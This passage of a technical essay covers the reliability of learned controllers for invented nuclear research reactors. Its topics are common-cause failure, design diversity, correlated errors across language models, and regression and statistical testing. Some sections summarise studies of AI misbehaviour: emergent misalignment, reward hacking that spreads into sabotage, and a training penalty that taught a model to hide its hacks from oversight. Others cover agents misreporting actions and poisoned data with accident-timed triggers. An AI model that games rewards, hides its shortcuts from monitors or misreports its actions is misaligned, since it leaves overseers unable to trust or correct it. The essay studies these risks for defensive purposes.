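| Chance that three or more sites have one | 5% | 1.2% |
| Chance that all ten have one | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Sharing updates does not change the average number of failures, and it makes trouble-free months more common. Whether sharing is worse depends on how much the sites rely on one another. If the reactors make a short-lived medical isotope and hospitals can manage with two down, a shared update makes a shortage about four times as likely. The central team could offset this increase if its pooled data and more thorough testing cut the share of bad updates from 5% to about 1.2%.

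A defect also needs a trigger to cause a failure. If the trigger is a rare local event, the first site affected can warn the other nine, which is an advantage of running the same version. If the trigger is a date, a heatwave or a fault in a shared data feed, all ten controllers may fail at once. Staggered installation would not prevent this once every site had the update.

Each site then applies the NRC's procedure by assuming that its controller withdraws the rod as far and as fast as the hardware allows. At the original reactor, that is a 40-millimetre movement, which adds 20 cents of reactivity. If one university has newer fuel and its rod adds 0.7 cents per millimetre, the same movement adds 28 cents. That university cannot use the other sites' analysis, even though its controller has the same weights.

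The ten protection systems may have a common defect of their own. Suppose each fails on one demand in 10,000 and a bad update makes a demand on all ten at the same moment. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one reactor goes unprotected is about one in 1,000, and the chance that all ten do is 10⁻⁴⁰. If 5% of failures come from a cause that disables all ten, the chance of losing every protection system is

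0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or five in a million.

Under the NRC's policy, an applicant assesses its own facility. A spurious shutdown is a safe outcome for each reactor, so ten separate assessments could all pass even though a shared fault might shut down all ten reactors at once and cut off hospitals' supply. The fleet would need its own assessment, and the central team that issues the updates is the obvious choice to do it.

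### Plausible wrong actions and several layers at once

Analysing lost functions and spurious actions separately works less well for an agent that responds to events. Suppose a coolant pump stops at the invented reactor. The core warms, power dips, and the controller withdraws its rod to restore power just when the fuel has less cooling. An analysis that considers rod withdrawal only in the absence of other accidents would miss this. An ordinary control loop might make the same mistake, but engineers can predict its response from its equation. For a network whose response may change each month, engineers should analyse every accident in the safety report in combination with the worst rod movement the hardware allows.

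That is manageable with one rod, but an agent that can switch 20 pieces of equipment on or off has about a million possible end states, even ignoring the order of its actions. If analysts assume the worst end state, they may have to conclude that the agent cannot be used. If they consider only the failures that seem likely, they are again relying on a judgement about the model's behaviour, which postulating a failure was meant to avoid.

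An agent's mistakes can also be harder to notice than an unwanted pump start. It might open one of two cooling valves and report that both are open, much like the partial start with a false display that worries the NRC. A language model could add a convincing explanation. Poisoned data can cause failures at worse times than an unintended defect would, because an attacker can choose a trigger that appears only during an accident.

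The greatest difficulty comes when one agent works in several layers of defence. In the backup pump example, suppose a language-model agent controls the pump, summarises alarms for the operators and plans maintenance on the second automatic system. A defect in the model stops the pump from starting and misleads the operators. Months of poor maintenance advice have also made the second system ten times more likely to fail. The added core damage frequency is now

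0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 10⁻⁴ per year,

which is 250 times the original figure. Three separate analyses, one for each of the agent's tasks, would not reveal this.

NRC staff warn that a system's functions can together be significant to risk even if none is on its own, and that some plants' risk models leave out digital components and the links between systems. NEI asked to count only the operator actions meant to compensate for a failure, but the staff insisted on including every action that the failure could affect. For a language-model agent, this could include any decision based on its advice. A facility can keep the analysis manageable by confining each agent to one layer and giving operators instruments whose readings do not pass through the agent. Separate agents built on the same base model would still need a joint analysis.

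## Choosing a backup that fails differently

A backup protects against a common-cause failure only if it keeps working when the main system fails. Engineers try to ensure this through diversity, which means performing the same protective function by different means. US design criteria require diversity in power reactors' protection systems as far as practical. Judging how much diversity is enough is harder than requiring it, and for a learning agent the answer can change with every update.

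### Six kinds of diversity

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303; Preckshot, 1994) is the NRC's basic guide to the subject. It distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the factors that contribute to each. The table gives the most effective factor for each kind and a possible counterpart for a learned controller.

| Kind | Most effective factor | Possible counterpart for a learned controller |
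|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A neural network backed up by a relay circuit |
| Equipment | Different makers of fundamentally different hardware | Different processors |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting rods and adding boron | A controller that moves a rod and a backup that adds boron |
| People | Different companies | Separate teams to choose training data and tests |
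| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | A controller that relies on neutron detectors and a backup that reads coolant temperature |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | A neural network and a fixed rule |

The kinds of diversity overlap. For example, a different type of processor needs a different compiler, so it also gives some protection against compiler faults like the one that affected Claude in 2025. However, Preckshot warns that two suppliers may buy the same circuit board and sell it under their own labels. Hiring a separate company with little nuclear experience may add diversity, but it may also introduce basic mistakes that experienced engineers would avoid. Different devices also still need to be separated, because analysts assume that they fail together if they depend on each other.

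Preckshot gives no formula for combining the six kinds. An analogue device easily counts as diverse from a digital one. To count as diverse, two digital systems from one developer, running on similar equipment, would probably need different software and either different functions or different signals.

This list omits training data, although two networks with different structures trained on the same data are like two programs written to one specification.

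*Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010), a later NRC report numbered NUREG/CR-7007, is meant for designers who already know they need more diversity. It offers a baseline set of criteria and a method of scoring how diverse a system is. In its 2024 review guidance, the NRC warned that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that applicants should not use it as their only justification. A high score may show that designers considered many kinds of difference, but it does not measure how often the two systems would fail together.

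### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known evidence on this question comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same requirements and a voter accepts the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared 241 results per run with those of a heavily tested reference program.

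The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and each shared fault that the researchers had examined appeared in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers.

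Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the development process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was small and that the programmers were students. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson noted in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had also used students and had published no test of statistical independence for the six programs. Counting identical faults cannot replace such a test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, tested for independence and also rejected it.

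The reply is convincing about independence, but the objection about scale is still partly valid. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and neither study shows how often large systems written by professionals would fail together. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they studied.

Their results also show that imperfect diversity can be useful. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a vote among three failed on about 40, a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million.

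### Why separate teams fail together

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. Let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose programs would fail on input x. If two programmers are drawn at random from this population, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

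P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the mean failure rate, which would be the probability of both versions failing if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Since a variance cannot be negative, two versions produced in this way cannot, on average, do better than versions that fail independently. They do equally well only if every input is equally difficult.

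Suppose that 1% of inputs each defeat a version with probability 0.1 and the rest never do. The mean failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and its square is one in a million. But

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the variance. Put another way, the second version fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but on one in ten of those that defeat the first.

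Analysts who conservatively assume that an agent has failed should therefore use the backup's failure probability in situations where the agent fails. That probability is 0.1 in this example, and using the backup's average of 0.001 instead would make the plant look 100 times safer than it is.

Under the same model, voting does harm when most versions fail on an input. If 60% fail, a majority vote among three gives the wrong answer about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single version.

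Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that designers deliberately develop by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. If method B in the example has trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the two versions never fail together. If half of the difficult inputs are the same for both methods, they fail together on one input in 20,000. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods in a two-out-of-three system that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

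Engineers have drawn different conclusions from this work. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family, while Boeing rejected it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that keeping software teams apart would restrict their contact with system engineers, who help to catch mistaken requirements. Both companies used diverse processors. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot settle the matter at the reliability aviation demands, because testers cannot run enough trials to confirm that software versions fail independently.

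### Shared errors among language models

Researchers can study shared errors among language models on a much larger scale, because hundreds of models have answered the same test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. In a set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

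More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often. Being from the same company added only about two points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. It has the form

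similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

In the same study, nine language models judged the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a facility uses one language model to check another's advice, the checker may therefore approve mistakes that it would make itself, even if it comes from a different company.

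Results from 2026 are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority sometimes chose a different answer.

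These figures probably overstate how far the models share defects. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so even models without shared defects could agree more often than random guessing would predict. Test questions can also be faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer, and in six of them the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. In forecasting, when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation among people, but that range comes from other research. A vote that counts weak models as much as the best one might also be less accurate than the best model alone, even if their errors were independent.

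Together, the studies make it unreasonable to assume that models from different suppliers fail independently, although none of them measures how often two reactor controllers fail in the same upset. Anyone who claims that two models fail independently should have to support the claim with measurements.

### Seeds, data, architectures and suppliers

Retraining the hypothetical reactor's controller with a different random seed is, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, another draw from the same population. The retrained controller can help with errors that depend on chance in training, but not with an upset that is missing from the training data.

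Staff can measure how much a backup trained with a different seed helps. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and retraining a network of 5,057 weights costs even less. Staff could train 50 controllers with different seeds and test them all in the same simulated upsets. If five of the 50 fail in one upset, about 0.8% of possible pairs would fail together, and if 45 fail, about 81% would. Averaging these percentages across upsets, weighted by how often each upset occurs, gives an estimate of the joint failure rate that Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes, but only for upsets that the simulator represents correctly.

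Training the networks on different data is more promising, provided that the datasets have different gaps. Two halves of the same year's plant records will both lack a pump failure if none occurred that year. If one network learns from plant records and the other from simulated accidents, each may cope with situations that the other handles badly. Littlewood and Miller's covariance could then be negative. Staff would still have to check that the two networks do not both depend on the same wrong fuel property in the simulator.

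A different architecture seems to help less. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on errors by only about eight percentage points, from about 40%. It is uncertain whether this applies to small control networks, but a new architecture cannot supply information that the training data lack.

Changing supplier protects mainly against faults in the supplier's own servers, compilers and updates. It protects less against errors of judgement, and buyers may not know whether two products are different. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one sold by Google and one by the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the models, but the two may be the same product under different names, like Preckshot's relabelled circuit board.

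Giving a second copy slightly different inputs can also help. Littlewood and colleagues describe a follow-up to the Knight and Leveson experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail, then ran it again. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. This suggests that separate sensors are worth having for the controller, but that staff cannot rely on them without knowing the fault.

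### Backups for the invented controller

The hypothetical reactor already has a protection system, but it acts on total power and its software could have its own defect. Suppose the university wants another backup and is considering four options, which the table compares in three situations.

| Backup | A coolant pump stops and the controller withdraws its rod | The controller withdraws its rod at full speed for no reason | The controller runs the reactor 2% too high for weeks |
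|---|---|---|---|
| Second network trained on the same records | Probably no help, because the records contain no pump failure | Probably helps | May learn that 102% is normal |
| Fixed-logic controller | Helps if engineers wrote a rule for low coolant flow | Helps | Helps if it averages power from its own detector |
| Analogue trip on high power and low coolant flow | Helps | Helps | No help, because 102% is below the trip setting |
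| Human operator | Helps if the alarm is clear and there is enough time | Too slow | Helps if the operator has a separate power display |

The second network is the weakest choice. It could catch some random errors, but it is most likely to fail in the unfamiliar situations where the university most needs a backup.

A fixed-logic controller uses rules that engineers can read and test, and retraining the learned controller does not change them. It can fail if a rule is missing or wrong. For example, a rule based only on power may withdraw the rod after a pump failure. The fixed-logic controller also needs its own computer and detector.

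The analogue trip differs most from the network because it needs no software and can use its own sensors. Its parts can still wear out, corrode or drift from their settings, and several may do so for the same reason. But *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* points out that hardware failures with a common cause are often spread over time. Technicians may therefore find the first faulty part before the others fail, whereas a software defect can disable every copy at once. Each trip added as a backup can also shut the reactor down needlessly.

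Operators are slow, but they can respond to events that no designer anticipated. Preckshot accepts manual action as a backup if operators have enough time and information. If the controller withdrew its rod at full speed while the reactor was at full power, the reactor could pass 110% in less than ten seconds, so operators cannot be the backup for that event. They are much better suited to noticing a small excess that lasts for weeks.

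The best combination for this reactor is probably the analogue trip for fast events and operators with an independent display for slow ones. A fixed-logic controller would help keep the reactor running after staff switch off the learned one. The university could add a second learned model as an extra alarm, as long as it can't cancel the other backups and the safety case doesn't rely on it.

### How retraining removes diversity

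Suppose the university does add a learned monitor that raises an alarm when the controller moves the rod wrongly. At first the two models are quite different, because the controller has learned from plant records and the monitor from simulated accidents. Staff test both on 10,000 stored upsets. The controller fails in 100, the monitor misses 100, and both fail together in only one, as expected if their failures were independent.

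Over the next year, staff retrain both models on the latest plant data to improve their everyday performance. Simulated accidents gradually drop out of the monitor's training set. At the end of the year, each model still fails in 100 of the stored upsets, but they now fail together in 50. The joint failure rate has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 200. Testing each model separately would not reveal this, because neither has become less accurate.

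The models can also become more alike if one learns from the other's outputs. For example, staff might train the monitor on the controller's past commands, treating them as correct, to avoid labelling data by hand. Such training can improve a model. Goel and colleagues found that stronger language models trained on weaker models' answers improved more when the two models differed more. But a model that learns from another's answers may also learn its mistakes.

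This can happen without any deliberate exchange, because the controller affects the plant data. If it runs the reactor at 102% for a month and staff retrain the monitor on that month's records, the monitor may learn to treat 102% as normal and no longer raise an alarm.

A joint test would reveal the loss of diversity. Before installing a new version of either model, staff would run it with the other model's in-service version on upsets that neither has trained on. They would count the cases in which both fail and compare that with the count at approval. In the example, the count would have risen from one to 50. Staff need to know the right response in each case, because measuring only how often the models disagree would not be enough when two models may agree more often because both have improved.

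They should also check the two models' training records for shared data and for labels that one model produced for the other. This can uncover a common source before it causes failures in the test, and it also helps with upsets missing from the stored set.

Freezing the monitor would prevent some of these problems, but retraining only the controller can still make the monitor less useful. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of the controller's 100 failures, and staff then train the controller with a penalty for every alarm. If training removes the 90 failures that set off alarms, the controller is much better, but the monitor catches none of the ten that remain. There are still ten joint failures, so the system would pass a test that checks only whether that number has risen. Staff should therefore also record what share of the controller's failures the monitor catches, and keep the monitor's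 alarms out of the controller's training.

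## Testing an updated model

The joint test covers only one property of an update, so staff also have to check whether the new version still does everything the old one did. Nuclear engineers have an established way to do this for conventional software.

### Retesting conventional software

Engineers begin with impact analysis, which identifies every part of a system that a change could affect. They then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on those parts to check that existing functions still work. Under IEEE 1012, the people who verify the software should do this whenever it changes.

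Suppose a programmer changes how the hypothetical reactor's protection software handles a missing power reading. An engineer looks for every module that calls the changed module or shares data with it, and checks whether the new code could delay anything else. The changed module feeds the median calculation that triggers the shutdown, but it doesn't affect the module that prints daily reports. The engineer might repeat 35 of the 400 tests, including the one for response time, and keep the other 365 results.

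This saves work because one module can affect another only through a few routes, such as calls, shared memory and processor time, and an engineer can trace them all.

### Why a retrained network has no unaffected parts

A neural network has no such boundaries. Write f(x) for the rod speed that the controller returns for signals x. If one training step uses a single record t, the speed at any other x changes by approximately

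change in f(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L(t)

where η is the size of the step, ∇L(t) describes how the error on the training record depends on each weight, and ∇f(x) describes how the speed at x depends on each weight. The change is zero only if the products of these terms cancel or the two inputs depend on no common weights. In the invented controller, one weight is a constant added to every speed. A step that raises it by 0.001 millimetres per second raises every speed by that amount, unless other weights happen to compensate. A correct impact analysis would therefore list every input the controller could receive.

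Staff can still measure where the behaviour has changed by running the old and new versions on the same million inputs and mapping the differences. A solver can also put an upper limit on the difference across a whole range of inputs. These methods are practical for a model with 12 signals and 5,057 weights, but not for a language model, whose possible inputs include any text.

Researchers have begun to study which parts of training cause which changes in larger models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This could become a partial substitute for impact analysis, since it links a change in behaviour to its cause. But researchers have to choose a trait before measuring it, so they may miss the unexpected changes that regression tests are meant to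 catch.

### Forgetting and broken cases

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on another, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In an early demonstration in 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to single digits, then trained it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set of sums, even though the new examples didn't contradict them.

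Forgetting still affects much larger models. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT trained language models and a simulated robot on new tasks, using either worked examples or reinforcement learning. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their old skills. The best predictor of forgetting was how much the new model's outputs on the new task differed from the old model's. A facility could calculate a similar figure for each update as a warning that takes little compute, but it would not show which skills had declined.

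An update can also fail on cases the old version handled, even if its average performance improves. Suppose the old controller handles 9,700 of 10,000 stored upsets and the new one handles 9,800. The new version may have fixed 250 of the old failures but failed on 150 upsets that the old one handled. Operators have learned to watch for the old version's failures, but they aren't prepared for the 150 new ones. Staff will see these only if they compare the two versions case by case.

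Tests can also mislead staff if every case has the same correct answer. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had collapsed between March and June, but their first test set contained only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so a change in the model's usual answer had looked like a loss of ability. Similarly, if a regression library contained only upsets in which the rod should move in, a controller that always inserted the rod would pass.

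### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully in ways that have no obvious connection to the training data, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. A reviewer who read only the code in the two datasets would have had no reason to expect different results.

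Reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, can have a similar effect. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that Anthropic trained in its own production coding environments in 2025, after preparing it with synthetic documents. Once the model learned to cheat there, it also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. The rise began roughly when successful cheating passed 2% of attempts. Either preventing the cheating or using more varied safety training stopped the wider change.

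The effect is less reliable in other models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Black et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to cheat, but serious misalignment appeared in only some of the tests and varied between models and runs. Staff at a facility therefore cannot infer from the training data whether a given update will have the problem.

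Cheating can also spread from trivial tasks to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious from 28% to 78%. In a related test, training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the cheating to spread.

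This matters for a language-model agent that summarises alarms and drafts maintenance notes, but it doesn't apply directly to the invented controller, which doesn't use language and has only one output. If staff fine-tune the agent to write shorter notes, they need to retest its alarm summaries as well, including how it behaves when an alarm contradicts its earlier advice.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

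A test that relies on the model's own account of its work can miss a change like this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example. In a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, wording associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

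If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks after the change for every 100 at the start. The number the model left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Suspicious phrases fell much more sharply than mentioned hacks, perhaps because the model discussed each hack more briefly. A facility that counted those phrases would have recorded a large improvement even though unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

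Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which supports the view that the penalty caused it to stop doing so in the other run. Black and colleagues found a similar effect when they penalised a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

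Staff who test an agent need to check its results against something it can't influence. If an agent reports that it has confirmed a valve position with two instruments, they should look in the instrument logs for both readings.

### How many demands are enough

Regression tests show that particular cases still work. To estimate how often a new version will fail, staff need a random sample of the demands it will meet in service. For the invented controller, let a demand be one upset, such as a detector failing, followed until the reactor is either steady or shut down. If the controller fails on each demand with probability p, and demands are independent, it passes n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, staff need

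0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2,

or 2,995 demands without a failure. Suppose each simulated demand takes five minutes.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free demands | One test rig | Ten test rigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days | 1 day |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 104 days | 10 days |

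With monthly retraining, one rig can support the claim of 1 in 1,000 before the next version arrives, but not the claim of 1 in 10,000, because staff would have trained three newer versions by the time the rig finished testing.

These figures assume no failures. If the controller fails once, staff need about 4,740 demands in total to make the middle claim. If they retrain it to fix the fault, the count restarts at zero because the controller is now a new version.

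Testing many candidates can also mislead staff. A version that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 5% chance of passing the middle test by luck. If staff train 20 such versions and test them until one passes, there is a 64% chance that one will pass, although none of the 20 meets the claim.

Testing cannot feasibly verify much stricter reliability targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, it would take more than 1.1 million years to see a single failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

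They also examine whether engineers could find and repair faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation is even less suitable for retraining, which can add failures as easily as remove them.

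Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that seldom receives an input but that engineers can test much faster than real time. Such a system may be testable even at very high reliability. The controller's upsets come closer to this case than flight control does, and 1 in 1,000 is a far more modest target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends this kind of statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

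### What parallel simulation leaves open

With enough computers, staff can run any of these tests in a day. But every computer runs the same simulator, so an error in it affects all the results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, points out that a simulation is only as good as its model of the world, and that physical tests cover too few situations.

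Let s be the share of real upsets that the simulator gets wrong. Staff who assume the worst must suppose that the controller fails in all of them, so

real failure probability ≤ (1 − s)p + s.

If s is 0.5% and p is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.6%. Even a million more successful simulations could not bring it below 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that s is under 0.5%, staff would have to compare the simulator with 598 real upsets and find no serious mismatch. If the reactor has 50 upsets a year, that takes about 12 years. Staff can speed this up by causing mild upsets on purpose, but they cannot safely cause the severe ones, where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

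The five-minute demands may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If staff generate 2,995 upsets by slightly varying 30 recorded ones, they have much less evidence than 2,995 independent upsets would provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develop ways to draw cautious conclusions from tests that may be correlated.

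### How much evidence a new version can inherit

Starting from nothing each month seems wasteful if the previous version performed well and the new one is probably better. Other regulators already accept this kind of argument. The US Food and Drug Administration can clear a new medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what such an argument can prove.

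Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete probability distribution for the system's failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. In the conservative version, assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. They then calculate with the distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic prediction.

Suppose the old system is known to fail on a fraction p of demands, and an assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is

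1 − (1 − p)c.

If p is 1 in 10,000 and c is 90%, this comes to about 1 in 10. The figure is so high because the assessor has made no claim about the other 10% of cases, where the system could, at worst, always fail. Even with complete confidence, the assessor can claim only that the new system is as good as the old one.

Tests help a great deal, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. After n tests without a failure, the worst case is the largest value, over all failure rates z above p, of

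[c·p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)·z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ].

The most damaging z is intermediate, because the tests would probably have exposed a very high z and a very low one does little harm. The table gives the results for an old system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Before tests | After 100 failure-free tests | After 3,000 failure-free tests |
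|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 5,200 |

On these figures, inherited evidence could save a lot of testing, but the two inputs are hard to justify for a retrained controller. A version in service for a month has been through about four upsets, so nobody knows its failure rate to within a factor of 1,000. Suppose staff are 95% sure that the old version's failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up, and staff can be only 85% sure that the new version's rate is below 1 in 10,000.

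Reviewers can become confident that a new version of conventional software is no worse by reading the change, but they learn little from reading a model's new weights. Staff might instead rely on their training procedure's record, but to know that, say, 57 of the last 60 updates were no worse than their predecessors, they would have had to measure failure rates near 1 in 10,000 for all 60, which is the testing they hoped to avoid.

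Confidence also falls with each update if staff compare each version only with the previous one. If they are 99% sure each time that the update did not make the controller worse, then after 24 updates they may be only 76% sure that none of them did.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution of possible failure rates as the starting point for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. This gives optimistic results once tests begin. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of demands. If the assessor assumes the same distribution for the new system, 300 tests without a failure reduce its expected failure probability to about 4.7 in 10,000. But suppose the new system would fail on only 0.3% of demands if the old one fails on 1%, and would be perfect otherwise. It is never worse than the old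 system, but its fault is harder to find, so after the same 300 tests its expected failure probability is about 8.7 in 10,000, almost twice as high.

Some evidence from the previous version of the controller still applies to a new one without any of these calculations. The gearbox still limits the rod's speed, the protection system has not changed, and the code that runs the network passed its tests. That evidence remains valid as long as the update did not change those parts. The evidence about the weights does not carry over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly argues that no one can assume evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change.

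### The missing failure probability

The formula for failure-free demands doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it works as well for a neural network as for a relay. But it needs a version that stays fixed, test demands that match those in service, and a reliable way to tell success from failure. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC caution that AI may perform differently in the plant from how it did in tests, because of biased data, different hardware or a different environment. They also state that no method exists for quantifying an AI component's failure probability. This is best read as a judgement that nobody yet knows how to guarantee the formula's conditions for AI.

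Later methods make good use of whatever an assessor can justify, but they still require the assessor to know how the tests relate to real use. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep operating without failure. Salako used conservative inference in 2020 to assess systems that sort inputs into two classes, and similar studies cover self-driving vehicles.

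A facility can reasonably use test results to reject bad versions and to estimate how often a controller will require the protection system to act. It would be unwise to use them to justify weakening that system.

### A test plan for the invented controller

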